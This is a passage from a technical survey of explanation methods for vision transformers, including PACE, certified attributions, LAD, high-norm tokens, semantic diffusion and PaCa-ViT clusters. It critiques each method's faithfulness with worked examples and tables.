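Stability and faithfulness don't always conflict. Yeh and colleagues found that averaging an explanation over slightly altered inputs usually made it more stable and more faithful, as long as the averaging was moderate. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion about training the network to resist adversarial changes.

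Wang and colleagues also offer a theorem that bounds the objective from above by a constant plus three amounts of mutual information, which is how much one quantity reveals about another: between tokens and explanation, between label and concepts, and between the concepts of the image and its copy. They conclude that maximising the objective is equivalent to maximising this sum. This conclusion is too strong, because a higher objective could at best raise the minimum value of the sum. For the label term, even that depends on the choice of constant. $L_f$ is the logarithm of a probability, so it is never positive, while mutual information is never negative. The inequality therefore holds even for concepts that reveal nothing about the label. A sharper constant, based on how varied the labels are, would fix this, but the mutual information would still include any information that had leaked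 from the label into the concepts.

PACE learned from the same kind of augmentation that the stability test uses, and its competitors did not. Training for a property is reasonable, but it makes the comparison with other methods less informative. A test with alterations that PACE had never seen would be fairer. Wang and colleagues also leave it unclear whether PACE has access to the altered copy during the test. Their appendix includes the copy in one list of the explainer's inputs but omits it from another. If the software uses the copy, the update rule pulls the two vectors together before the test compares them.

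### Guarantees against small changes

PACE's error of 0.11 is a measured average, and an adversary could look for an alteration that causes a much larger error. Two other approaches prove that part of an explanation will stay the same.

Hu and colleagues call a vision transformer an FViT if it meets two conditions for every change to the input up to a size $R$. At least a share $\beta$ of the $k$ positions with the highest attention must remain in the top $k$, and the prediction may change by at most a small, fixed amount. To build an FViT without new training, they add random noise to the image, clean it with a diffusion model (a network trained to restore noisy images) and pass the result to an existing vision transformer. Their theorem gives an amount of noise that is enough to meet the conditions for a chosen $R$.

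The guarantee is not far from the best possible. On ImageNet images that the system classified correctly within $R$, Hu and colleagues found a successful attack at distance $1.5R$ in 23% of cases and at $2R$ in 64%. The guarantee requires a lot of computation. One pass of cleaning takes about 0.32 seconds at their default noise level, and they suggest repeating it up to 100,000 times, which would take almost nine hours if the passes ran one after another.

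Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, give a guarantee for single pixels that works with any attribution method. They mark a chosen percentage of pixels with the highest scores as important and the rest as unimportant. They then recompute the map for 100 noisy versions of the image. If a pixel has the same mark with a probability above 75%, they certify it, and otherwise they leave it undecided. The mark of a certified pixel stays the same for every change shorter than

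$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau),$$

where $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise, $\tau$ is the threshold of 0.75, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.15$, this gives a radius of 0.10. The guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence, because it relies on a sample of noisy images.

| Method | What stays the same | For which changes |
|---|---|---|
| PACE | The concept vector, approximately and on average | Augmentations like those in training |
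| FViT | A share β of the top attention positions, and nearly the whole prediction | Every change up to R |
| Certified attributions | The important or unimportant mark of each certified pixel | Every change up to R |

The proved guarantees cover much smaller changes than PACE's test does. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.10 allows one value to change by 0.10, or all 150,528 values to change by about a fifteenth of a brightness step each. The guarantees also apply to modified objects, Hu and colleagues' to the vision transformer together with the noise and the cleaning, and Anani and colleagues' to the map of marks after smoothing. Anani and colleagues' procedure would suit PACE fairly well, since PACE already sorts patches into groups and one could certify each patch's leading concept.

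The objection to constant explanations applies to both guarantees, because a network with fixed attention and a fixed prediction would qualify as an FViT for any $R$. Hu and colleagues also have separate evidence that their maps are informative. In a deletion test on attacked images, the area under the accuracy curve was 15.3 with noise and cleaning, much better than the 38.1 without either.

Anani and colleagues found nearly constant explanations in practice. They tested twelve attribution methods on five networks, including ViT-B/16. In the final layer of ResNet-18, plain gradients and a variant called guided backpropagation produced almost the same grid pattern for every image. These maps had some of the highest shares of certified pixels. But in images made by joining four photographs of different classes, the maps located the right photograph no better than chance. The maps still did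 well in a deletion test, where the network's confidence fell steeply after the first step. Anani and colleagues suspect that deleting pixels in a grid disrupts the network wherever the object is.

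## Language-anchored concepts on ViT-B/16, and what patch tokens contribute to the prediction

PACE's concepts come without names, so a person has to look at image crops to decide that a concept means, for example, "long wings". *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (Akash, Bhusal and colleagues, 2026) starts from the names instead, using a method called Language-Anchored Decomposition (LAD) that works well on convolutional networks. ViT-B/16 kept 98% of its predictions when LAD's reconstruction replaced the patch tokens, but removing the concepts changed almost nothing. This is partly because of how the CLS token collects information. Another difficulty is that a patch token may not describe its own patch.

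### Names first, directions second

For each class, a language model proposes 25 short visual descriptions, such as "pointy ears" for a cat. LAD then uses CLIP to locate them. It draws a small red circle at one position of a grid, measures how well the circled image matches the text "a photo of pointy ears", and repeats this for every position and description. The results form a matrix $S$ with one row per position and one column per description.

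LAD starts from non-negative matrix factorisation, $A \approx ZD$, but fixes the codes $Z$ at $S$ and learns only the dictionary $D$:

$$\min_{D \ge 0}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert A - SD \rVert_F^2 .$$

Each row of $D$ is then the direction in the network's activations that best matches one name. To explain a new image, LAD holds $D$ fixed and finds the non-negative strengths that best reconstruct the image's activations. This step doesn't use CLIP, so a direction keeps its name even if it responds to something else in the new image. The percentage LAD shows beside each name is the concept's share of the reconstruction, not of the class score.

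Akash and colleagues use three measures, and higher is better for all of them. Accuracy (Acc) is the share of images for which the network predicts the same class from the rebuilt activations as from the real ones. Concept insertion (C-Ins) measures how much performance recovers as the top concepts are added back, and concept deletion (C-Del) measures how much performance drops as they are removed. C-Del differs from the usual deletion area, where lower is better.

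| Network and images | Acc | C-Ins | C-Del |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34, 500 ImageNet classes | 1.000 | 0.973 | 0.902 |
| DenseNet-121, photographs of the retina | 1.000 | 0.980 | 0.954 |
| ConvNeXt-Small, skin lesions | 1.000 | 0.980 | 0.418 |
| ViT-B/16, 500 ImageNet classes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

On ResNet-34, fixing the codes supplied labels and also gave a higher C-Del. When Akash and colleagues let the algorithm learn the codes too, accuracy stayed at 1.000 but C-Del fell to 0.507. They attribute the low C-Del on skin lesions to concepts that mostly cover the edge of the lesion, while the network relies on the lesion's interior.

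### What the three scores on ViT-B/16 measure

Akash and colleagues decomposed the patch tokens entering the vision transformer's last block, kept the CLS token at its original value, and then ran the last block and the classifier. They report a negative result and give two reasons. First, the classifier takes the CLS token as input, and this token still carries information from the original run, so removing concepts from the patch tokens has little effect. Second, the concept maps are poorly localised. They conclude that transformers need a method built on the CLS token's attention and a deletion test that accounts for the CLS token.

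The explanation for C-Del is convincing, but it also applies to accuracy and C-Ins. Akash and colleagues take the high values of these two scores as evidence that LAD reconstructs the representation well. But if the CLS token already determines the prediction, almost any patch tokens would give high values on both. If C-Ins is the area under an accuracy curve and C-Del is one minus such an area, a network that repeats its original prediction for 98% of images, whichever concepts are present, would score 0.98 on accuracy, 0.98 on C-Ins and 0.02 on C-Del.

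The non-negativity constraint is another reason for doubt. LAD's strengths and directions are non-negative, so its rebuilt tokens are too, but real tokens contain many negative numbers. Akash and colleagues say that LAD runs on patch tokens without modification. If they kept the constraint, the reconstruction replaced every negative entry with zero or a positive number. An accuracy of 0.98 after that would be better evidence that the prediction barely depends on these tokens than that the reconstruction is good. To settle the matter, one could replace all 196 patch tokens with their average over the dataset, keep the CLS token, and measure the accuracy again.

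The maps are separate evidence. The map for "large ears" covers an elephant's whole head, and the one for "cold blooded" highlights the rock and water around a crocodile, though "yellow peel" does fall on the banana. Some of these concepts are poor tests of localization, because being cold-blooded has no location in a photograph and a "hunting stance" involves the whole bear. The elephant's ears are a fairer test, and LAD locates such parts well on convolutional networks. Still, a map that misses the ears is implausible rather than unfaithful, since the network may not keep information about the ears in the tokens at that position.

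### Where an ablation can reach the output

The last block shows exactly what patch tokens can and cannot do. Let $c$ be the CLS token that enters the block. With a single attention head, and leaving out normalisation, the block computes

$$c' = c + W\Bigl(\alpha_0 v_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{N} \alpha_i v_i\Bigr), \qquad c'' = c' + \mathrm{MLP}(c'), \qquad y = g(c'').$$

Here $v_0$ is the CLS token's value vector, $v_i$ is that of patch token $i$, the $\alpha$'s are the attention weights, $W$ is a learned matrix, MLP is the small network that processes each token separately, and $g$ is the classifier. The block computes the value vectors and attention weights from its input tokens. The formula for $y$ does not include the block's output patch tokens.

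This is why replacing the final patch tokens with anything leaves the output unchanged. The gradient with respect to them is zero, and removing any cluster of them has no effect, even if the clusters predict the class well. A non-zero score for such a cluster must come from outside the network, such as from the second classifier that PACE fits to its concepts.

If the ablation happens before the last block, the patch tokens do matter, but only through the sum over $i$. The incoming $c$ already contains what the CLS token gathered in the eleven earlier blocks. Suppose the CLS token enters the last block with a lead of 9 points for "duck" over the next class, and the patch tokens add 1 more. Deleting every patch token then reduces the lead from 10 to 9, a 10% drop that would be missed by counting only changed predictions.

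Other vision transformers average the patch tokens instead. Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, name Swin and PVT, two families of transformers that merge patches in stages, as examples. If the classifier is linear and any normalisation comes before the averaging, the class score is

$$y = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w^\top p_i + b,$$

where $p_i$ is a final patch token and $w$ and $b$ are the classifier's weights for the class. Setting the tokens of a cluster to zero lowers the score by exactly the sum of their terms, and the effects of separate clusters add up. LAD's deletion test works on convolutional networks for the same reason: their classifiers read an average of the activations that LAD rebuilds, and nothing bypasses them.

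| Where the tokens change | Classifier reads only the CLS token | Classifier reads the average patch token |
|---|---|---|
| Before block 1 | Effect through all 12 blocks | Effect through all 12 blocks and the average |
| Before block 12 | Effect through one attention stage, while the CLS token keeps what it gathered earlier | Effect through one attention stage and the average |
| After the attention stage of block 12 | None | Effect through the average |

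Running LAD on a transformer that averages its patch tokens would be a useful next experiment. If C-Del rose but the maps stayed diffuse, the preserved CLS token would explain the low score but not the diffuse maps.

If a model predicts from the CLS token, the analyst has to remove a cluster early to measure its full contribution. The analyst can drop the cluster's patches before the first block, but a cluster found in block 11 then serves only as a list of positions. The analyst can also mask the CLS token's attention to the cluster in every block, but information from the cluster can still reach the CLS token through other patch tokens. CAAP avoids the preserved CLS token by inserting tokens into a blank run.

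In some models, information can also bypass the patch tokens through registers, which are extra tokens that belong to no patch and that the model can use as working space. *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, discussed below, introduced them for image models. *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features* (2025) points out that in models with registers, the CLS token's attention output is partly a sum over patches and partly a sum over registers. Removing a patch cluster in a late block leaves the CLS token and the registers intact, including any information they have already received from the cluster.

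### Patch tokens with unusually large norms

Even when an ablation removes the tokens at the beak's location, it measures the effect of the beak only if those tokens describe the beak. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, found that this assumption fails for some patch tokens. In large models, a few tokens have a much larger norm (the length of the vector) than the rest, and they mostly sit in uniform areas such as the background. A classifier given one of these tokens recognises the whole image much more accurately than one given an ordinary patch token. But a patch's position and pixels are harder to predict from these tokens than from ordinary ones.

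Darcet and colleagues suggest that large, well-trained models learn to recognise redundant patches and use their tokens to store and process information about the whole image. Registers give the model other tokens to use for this. When Darcet and colleagues added registers during training, the large norms disappeared from the patch tokens. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) removes these large norms without retraining, by editing the activations of the neurons that create them.

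Baxevanakis and colleagues repeated the experiments and confirmed several of the findings for DINOv2-G, the largest DINOv2 model. In that model, patches with high-norm tokens were about 2.5 times as likely as others to lie in areas with little information. Other findings did not generalise. High-norm tokens also appear in small models, and OpenCLIP-B has at least as many as the much larger OpenCLIP-H. In DINOv2-L, some tokens receive a lot of attention from the CLS token without having a large norm, so an odd spot on an attention map is not necessarily a high-norm token. For several tests, Baxevanakis and colleagues defined high-norm tokens as the 2% of tokens with the largest norms in each model. Every model has such tokens, so this definition alone cannot show that a model has real outliers.

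Such tokens can distort clustering. If a token is ten times as long as the others, its squared distance from an ordinary centroid is about a hundred times as large, so k-means tends to give the long tokens a cluster of their own. That cluster might appear on the map as a few scattered patches of sky. Removing it could change the class score, but this would not show that the network relies on the sky.

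High-norm tokens also weaken input stability. Ro, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Semantics*, took two crops of the same image, shifted by one patch in each direction. The overlapping patches had identical pixels, and only their positions and the edges of the picture differed. Ro and colleagues measured how far the last layer's attention moved between the crops, using the earth mover's distance, the average distance that one distribution has to travel to match the other. With CLIP-B/16 on 1,000 images, attention to ordinary tokens moved by 2.5 patch widths, and attention to high-norm tokens by 5.4.

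Two random points on the shared 13 by 13 patch grid are about 6.8 apart, so the high-norm tokens moved almost at random. The gap between 2.5 and 5.4 probably exaggerates the difference, because attention spread over many ordinary tokens overlaps with itself more easily than attention concentrated on a few. Even so, a one-patch shift is a good test for any cluster-level explanation, because the same patches should stay in the same clusters.

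Ro and colleagues applied this test to each entry of sparse autoencoders trained on CLIP. Most entries stayed in place, but a separate group moved a lot. Removing each group separately from CLIP's vectors suggested that the stable entries carry fine spatial detail and the unstable ones describe the whole scene. The instability here is partly a property of the network's vectors, and changing the clustering algorithm cannot remove that part.

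### Semantic diffusion

Registers do not make the remaining patch tokens local. *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (Shi, Yu and Yang, 2026) measures how often the final-layer patch token most similar to the CLS token lies inside the box around the object. For a ViT trained on ImageNet labels, it did in 42.7% of images without registers and 41.5% with them. For a ResNet, with its average feature in place of the CLS token, the figure was 68.4%.

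Shi and colleagues also masked image patches. Removing the half whose tokens were most similar to the CLS token did not reduce ViT-B/16's accuracy and could raise it slightly. Removing the least similar patches made accuracy collapse. They conclude that information about the object spreads into background tokens during training, because the label applies to the whole image and attention connects every patch. When they restricted attention to local windows in all layers of a small ViT, the share of hits inside the box rose from 50.1% to 59.8%, but accuracy fell from 72.3% to 63.9%.

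The masking result is strong evidence that the classifier doesn't need the content of those background patches. It may still need their tokens, because a masked patch keeps its token, which can collect information about the object in later blocks. Similarity to the CLS token is weaker evidence. The training loss of a CLS-only classifier doesn't depend on the final patch tokens, so their similarity may not reflect what the classifier used.

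The similarity between the CLS token and the patch tokens also depends on where it is measured. Marouani, Siméoni and colleagues found in *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers* (2026) that self-attention makes them much more alike, while the normalisation step before attention brings their similarity close to zero. Clustering the tokens before normalisation may therefore give different clusters from clustering them after it, even within one block.

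Su (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need Better Token Interaction*, uses the term "semantic diffusion" for the spread of information about the whole image through the patch tokens, including tokens whose own patches don't justify it. This happens because it is the easiest solution for the network to learn during training. Su considers some of this global information useful. Tokens from early layers match the object's location better than those from late layers, but they are much worse for segmentation, the task of labelling every part of an image. Adding the CLS token to the patch tokens also improves segmentation.

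Su therefore made attention more selective instead of restricting its range. Su replaced the softmax with a function called entmax-1.5, which can give a token a weight of exactly zero:

$$\alpha_i = \Bigl[\max\Bigl(0, \frac{s_i - \tau}{2}\Bigr)\Bigr]^2,$$

where $s_i$ is the attention score of token $i$ and the threshold $\tau$ makes the weights sum to one. For two tokens with scores of 2 and 0, the softmax gives weights of 0.88 and 0.12, and entmax-1.5 gives 1 and 0.

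The experiment used a small DINO model trained for 200 epochs on ImageNet. On the PASCAL VOC images, the overlap between predicted and true regions rose from 42.8% to 48.8%, compared with 44.3% for a model with four registers. The gains on two other segmentation datasets were about 2.1 and 1.1 points. Classification accuracy rose from 69.5% to 70.1%.

These results fit semantic diffusion but do not measure it directly, and better segmentation could have other causes. A more direct test would change the pixels of one patch and measure how much distant tokens change, with and without entmax. Su acknowledges that the study covers one small model and does not test several random seeds. If the finding holds up, selective attention would also help with ablation, because a token with an attention weight of exactly zero contributes nothing to the receiving token in that head.

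### Decoding a patch token does not show what it contributes

A popular shortcut for scoring patch tokens is to decode them by applying the classifier, which normally takes the CLS token as input, to each one and mapping the resulting class scores. Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026), in *The Explainability Illusion*, tested whether such maps can be trusted. For each image, they compared the average score on the object with that on the background. They call a model aligned if the object scores higher in at least two thirds of images, inverted if it does so in less than one third, and unexplainable in between.

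For classifiers that read only the CLS token, they decoded the tokens before the last block, since training doesn't act on the final ones. The object scored higher in the following shares of images:

| Model | Object scores higher | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 98.4% | Aligned |
| DeiT-B/16 | 92.2% | Aligned |
| DINOv2-L/14 | 63.5% | Unexplainable |
| ViT-B/16 trained with SAM | 6.4% | Inverted |
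| CLIP-B/16 | 2.0% | Inverted |
| DeiT-S/16 | 1.4% | Inverted |

SAM is a training procedure that favours solutions where small changes to the weights do little harm. All the classifiers in the comparison have high accuracy, so an inverted map does not indicate a bad model. All 26 models trained to match images with text had inverted maps. Schaffer and colleagues also trained hundreds of small transformers on synthetic images, and changing only the random seed sometimes changed the type of map.

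They proved that the output cannot reveal the type. A simplified version of their construction shows why. Let $e_i$ be the evidence for a class in patch $i$, and let $E$ be the sum over all patches. The attention stage adds $\alpha E$ to every token, where $\alpha$ is a number fixed by the weights. The CLS token starts at zero and ends at $\alpha E$, and the classifier divides by $\alpha$ to recover $E$. A patch token also keeps its own evidence, so decoding it gives

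$$\frac{e_i + \alpha E}{\alpha} = E + \frac{e_i}{\alpha}.$$

For an image with evidence of 4 in one object patch and 0 in two background patches, the results are:

| α | CLS token | Decoded object patch | Decoded background patch | Drop in output if the object's evidence is removed before attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| −1 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 100 | 4 | 4.04 | 4 | 4 |

The prediction and the effect of a properly placed ablation are the same in all three rows. Only the decoded map changes. In the second row, it marks the background and leaves the object blank.

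The construction also affects clustering. Within one image, the difference between two tokens is $e_i - e_j$, whatever $\alpha$ is, so k-means finds the same groups in all three models. Across images, $\alpha E$ varies, and when $\alpha$ is large this variation outweighs all other differences between tokens. If half the images contain the object, k-means with two clusters then puts all tokens from those images in one cluster and all remaining tokens in the other. The clusters predict the class perfectly but contain no information about where the object is.

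The construction is simpler than real networks. It has a single attention stage, and it decodes tokens that can no longer affect the output. Schaffer and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't predict which type of map a real model will have. But it does prove that accurate classification doesn't constrain the decoded map, so an analyst should test the map on the model in question before using it.

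### Concepts that fire away from the object

*Into the Rabbit Hull* found a related pattern in the concepts of a sparse autoencoder. The study trained a dictionary of 32,000 entries on the final tokens of DINOv2-B with four registers, then ranked the entries by their contribution to a linear ImageNet classifier. For many classes, such as rabbit, fox and cat, one of the top entries was active almost everywhere except on the animal. The study calls these "Elsewhere" concepts.

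Such a concept stops activating when the animal is removed, even though its map makes it look like a background detector. To check what drives the concept, the researchers masked random parts of the image and recorded its activation, using 8,000 runs for each explanation. The animal was the most important region. Masking introduces its own distortions, but here it agrees with the simpler observation from removing the animal.

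This pattern is possible because DINOv2's classifier reads the average patch token together with the CLS token, so evidence for "rabbit" contributes to the score whichever token holds it. If 20 of an image's 256 patch tokens lie on the rabbit and contribute 1 point each, and the other 236 contribute 0.2 each, the background cluster accounts for about 70% of the total. Removing that cluster at the last layer would lower the score by that much, so the attribution is causally faithful for the tokens. But it does not show that the network recognises rabbits by their surroundings, because without the rabbit the same tokens would contribute nothing.

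The study interprets the concepts as a kind of logic, "not the object, but the object exists", and suggests that spreading the evidence protects the classifier when something covers part of the object. The masking experiment shows that the concepts depend on the object, but it doesn't test either idea.

Hundreds of other entries were active only on the registers and respond to properties of the whole scene, such as lighting, motion blur or artistic style. So the registers hold some global information, but the "Elsewhere" concepts remain in the patch tokens. Late tokens also contain less information about their position. A linear decoder could recover a token's exact place on the grid up to about layer 8, but was much less accurate in later layers.

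### Tokens as sums of mixtures

*Into the Rabbit Hull* goes on to propose a different geometry for these vectors, the Minkowski Representation Hypothesis. A convex mixture is a weighted average whose weights are non-negative and sum to one. Under the hypothesis, a token is the sum of a few convex mixtures, each from its own group of reference points, called archetypes:

$$x = \sum_{t \in T} z_t D_t, \qquad z_t \ge 0, \quad \text{with the entries of each } z_t \text{ summing to } 1.$$

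Here $D_t$ contains the archetypes of group $t$, and $T$ is the small set of groups that the token uses. For example, the vector for a brown, fluffy rabbit might be the sum of three vectors, one from a group for animals, one from a group for colours and one from a group for textures.

If this is right, assigning each token to one cluster systematically loses information. For example, suppose tokens differ in object (beak or water) and in light (sun or shade), with a distance of 2 between beak and water and 3 between sun and shade. With two clusters, k-means splits the tokens by light, because this leaves an average squared distance to the cluster centroid of 1, compared with 2.25 for a split by object. Each cluster then contains both beak and water tokens, so if any one beak token is enough for the prediction, removing either cluster does not change it.

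If the two distances were equal, both splits would be equally good, and the result would depend on the random start. Adding clusters helps only up to a point, because k-means needs a separate centroid for every combination of archetypes it represents. Three groups of ten archetypes need only 30 reference points, but there are 1,000 ways to take one archetype from each group. Letting a token belong partly to several clusters does not fully solve the problem if the shares must sum to one, as in PACE, because a larger share for "beak" then leaves less for "sunlit".

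The theoretical support comes from attention. Each head outputs an average of value vectors with softmax weights, and the block applies a linear map to the head outputs and sums them, so the attention output is a sum of convex mixtures. The hypothesis requires more than this, because it needs archetypes that many images share, while the reference points in the proof are value vectors that change with every image. The argument also leaves out the MLP and the residual connection in each block.

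The study reports three observations from DINOv2-B. A straight line between two tokens quickly leaves the region where real tokens lie, while a path through neighbouring tokens stays close to it. Ten archetypes per image reconstruct the tokens with lower error than the sparse autoencoder. Archetypes also tend to be active together in blocks, as the hypothesis predicts. The second result is weaker evidence if the archetypes were fitted to each image separately, since the autoencoder had to use one dictionary for every image. In that case, it may show only that the tokens of a single image vary in few directions. The study calls its evidence preliminary and notes that other geometries could produce the same patterns.

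Even if the hypothesis is true, the vectors of one layer do not determine the groups. For example, a regular hexagon is the sum of two triangles and also the sum of three line segments. An algorithm given only the hexagon cannot identify which shapes produced it, and two algorithms could return different groups that fit equally well. The study suggests that attention weights and activations from earlier layers may contain the missing information.

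## PaCa-ViT: clusters built into the attention layer

The clusters in the earlier sections came from algorithms run on a trained network, so the network never used them as units. *PaCa-ViT* (Grainger, Paniagua et al., 2022) makes clusters part of the network. In its patch-to-cluster attention (PaCa), each patch attends to a small set of cluster tokens instead of to every other patch. The network learns these clusters during training, and users can display them as maps of the image.

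### From patches to clusters and back

PaCa-ViT builds on PVTv2, a vision transformer that works in four stages and merges neighbouring patches between them. Let $X$ be the matrix of patch tokens, with $N$ rows and $d$ columns. A small clustering module gives each patch $i$ a score $u_{im}$ for each cluster $m$. A softmax over the patches turns the scores into weights, and each cluster token is a weighted average of the patch tokens, followed by a normalisation:

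$$C_{im} = \frac{\exp(u_{im})}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(u_{jm})}, \qquad Z = \text{LayerNorm}(C^\top X).$$

In PaCa-ViT, each cluster's weights sum to one across patches, but a patch's weights need not sum to one across clusters. A patch can therefore have a high weight in several clusters or almost no weight in any. In PACE, each patch's memberships sum to one across the concepts.

The patches then supply the queries, and the clusters supply the keys and values. For a single head,

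$$Y = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V, \qquad Q = XW_Q,\quad K = ZW_K,\quad V = ZW_V.$$

$Y$ has one row per patch, and the block adds each row to that patch's token. The main models use 100 clusters in each of the first three stages and ordinary attention in the fourth, where few patches remain.

With 196 tokens, ordinary attention makes 196 × 196 = 38,416 comparisons per head. Attention to 100 clusters makes 19,600, and attention to 49 makes 9,604. The overall saving is smaller because the network also has to form the clusters. Excluding the linear maps that produce queries, keys and values, ordinary attention takes about 77,000 multiplications per vector entry, half to compare tokens and half to average their values. Attention to 100 clusters takes about 39,000, plus 20,000 to average the patches into cluster tokens. The first block of each stage saves nothing because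 it needs about 20,000 more to compute the cluster scores. The other blocks in the stage reuse those scores.

The difference is much greater for larger images. At 1,280 by 800 pixels, the first stage has 64,000 patches, and using 100 clusters reduces the number of comparisons from about 4.1 billion to 6.4 million. The measured totals differ less because PVTv2 already reduces its attention computation in another way. PaCa-Small needs 5.5 billion operations for a 224 by 224 image, while the similarly sized PVTv2-B2 needs 3.9 billion. In object detection on large images, PaCa-Small needs 296 billion and PVTv2-B2 needs 325 billion.

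### The argument from design

In *PDiscoFormer*, Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues describe explicitly detecting an object's parts and reasoning on them as a step towards inherently interpretable models. A similar argument could be made for PaCa-ViT. In its first three stages, cluster tokens are the only source of keys and values, so everything a patch receives from other patches through attention has passed through a cluster. The clusters on a PaCa-ViT map are therefore units that the model computes with, unlike k-means clusters of finished tokens.

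That is true, and it is not true of any of the methods in the earlier sections. But the claim is about the attention step, and the displayed map covers only half of that step. The map shows which patches went into a cluster token, not which patches attended to the token afterwards. A cluster that no patch attends to can still have a map as sharp as any other. The map also has no attribution score and is the same for every class.

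Information can also bypass the clusters. The residual connection carries each patch token past the attention step unchanged, even if the patch has almost no weight in any cluster. The second half of each block contains a small convolution that passes information between neighbouring patches. In the fourth stage, all patches attend to each other directly.

An ablation suggests that these other routes matter. When Grainger and colleagues trained a network with 2 clusters per stage instead of 100, its ImageNet accuracy was 82.3%, only 0.8 points lower, even though each head could give a patch only a mixture of two vectors. They take this as a sign of robustness and also observe that some of the 100 clusters are redundant. Much of what the classifier needs probably never depended on a fine division into clusters. However, the network with 2 clusters was trained separately, so it may rely on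 the other routes more than the network with 100 does.

Sharing the weights within a stage is also a problem because the patch tokens change from block to block but the map does not, so the same map stands for a different cluster token in each block.

### What the patches bring into a cluster

Even a complete account of the weights would show only where a cluster's tokens are on the grid, but patch tokens can contain information about the whole image. Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*, measured how much this affects explanations based on object parts. They divided birds and faces into parts, averaged the patch tokens in each part, and trained a linear classifier on each average to predict attributes such as bill colour. Part specificity is the average precision with the right part minus the average precision with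 the wrong parts. It would be near zero if the wing's tokens predicted bill colour as well as the bill's tokens did.

A low value could simply mean that birds with a certain bill tend to have a certain wing. Aniraj and colleagues therefore computed a reference value by letting tokens in every layer attend only to tokens of the same part, so that no information could cross between parts inside the network.

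| Network | Birds, ordinary attention | Birds, isolated parts | Faces, ordinary attention | Faces, isolated parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.019 | 0.070 | 0.036 | 0.266 |
| DINOv2 | 0.032 | 0.062 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CLIP | 0.025 | 0.062 | 0.040 | 0.272 |

The gap is large for all three networks, especially on faces. Aniraj and colleagues conclude that attention to parts cannot give faithful explanations when the tokens already mix information from the whole object. The experiment shows that the information is present in the wrong part, but it does not show that a given classifier uses it there. Readers of a cluster map still have serious reason for doubt, because a cluster over the wing could contain information about the colour of the bill.

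Aniraj and colleagues' remedy is a second transformer that processes each part separately, which roughly doubles the computation. On chest X-rays, they measured how often the part that most strongly predicted a finding overlapped the area radiologists had marked. The share rose from 0.58 to 0.76 with hard masks that pass gradients as if they were soft. It fell to 0.28 with soft masks, which let every patch contribute a little, and they attribute the fall to leakage between parts. PaCa-ViT may have the same problem, because its softmax weights are never exactly zero. However, ordinary hard masks also prevent leakage and reached only 0.56, so isolating the parts doesn't explain the improvement by itself.

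### Keeping only one cluster's part of the image

Grainger and colleagues test their clusters by masking the image. They take a cluster's scores from before the softmax, convert each to a value between 0 and 1 with a sigmoid, and keep the patches whose value is above the mean. They black out the rest of the image and run the network again. They put the cluster in a positive group if the network still predicts the correct class, and in a negative group if it doesn't.

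They show the results for all 100 third-stage clusters of two photographs that the network classified correctly. Each photograph has clusters in both groups. For one photograph, many of the masked versions receive a higher probability for the correct class than the full image does.

A cluster in the positive group covers an area sufficient for the prediction, but this test may be easy to pass. If the values are spread evenly around their mean, the mask keeps half the image, and Jain and colleagues found that a vision transformer usually still works well when patches are missing. Random masks of the same size would show how many clusters should pass by chance. The outline of a blacked-out area can also reveal what was there, as in the goldfish photograph.

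The mask can also differ a good deal from the weights the model uses. Suppose half the patches score 0.1 for a cluster and the other half score −0.1. The mask keeps the first half and hides the second, but the softmax gives the hidden half 45% of the weight. If four patches instead score 4, 2, 1 and 0, the mask shows the first two identically, although their weights are 0.83 and 0.11.

The test does not measure whether a cluster's area is necessary, because it never removes that area while keeping the rest. Many areas may each be sufficient, in which case none of them is necessary. If each of the 100 masks keeps 98 of the 196 patches, an average patch lies in 50 masks, so the areas overlap heavily. A cluster in the negative group could still be necessary if the network needs its area together with another cluster's.

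A more basic limitation is that the network computes new clusters for each masked image, so the test evaluates a region of the picture rather than the original cluster token. A more direct experiment would leave the image intact, delete one cluster's key and value in every block of the stage, and record the class score. This is easy in PaCa-ViT because the softmax works with any number of clusters. Since some clusters are redundant, deleting random sets of them, as VTCD does, would be better than deleting one at a time.

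A trained PaCa-ViT always assigns the same clusters to a given image, so its run stability in the usual sense is perfect. Training with another seed may produce different clusters, but it also produces a different network. The clusters of two such networks could disagree completely and still explain each network faithfully. Agreement would matter more to someone who wanted to treat the clusters as facts about an object class, such as ducks, rather than about one network. Grainger and colleagues did not compare the clusters of separately trained networks.

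### Three other places to put the clusters

Later designs form clusters before the transformer, partway through it, or after it. The SPiT model in *A Spitting Image* (Aasan, Kolbjørnsen and colleagues, 2024) replaces square patches with irregular regions called superpixels. *ClustViT* (Montello, Güldenring and Nalpantidis, 2025) merges similar tokens between two blocks to save computation. *DisParQ* (Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) converts the output of a frozen network into a short list of parts. The table compares each design's accuracy with that of a similar network without its clusters.

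| Design | Task | With clusters | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaCa-ViT (Small) | ImageNet accuracy | 83.1% | 82.0% (PVTv2-B2) |
| SPiT | ImageNet accuracy | 80.4% | 80.5% (ViT-B/16) |
| ClustViT, 3 clusters | Segmentation overlap on ADE20K | 46.1% | 49.2% (ViT-B) |
| DisParQ | ImageNet accuracy | 83.2% | 83.4% (DINOv2-B) |

PaCa-ViT's gain may not be due to the clusters, because the model also uses about 40% more operations than PVTv2-B2 at this image size. But in three of the four designs, clusters reduce accuracy only slightly or not at all.

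#### SPiT: clusters of pixels

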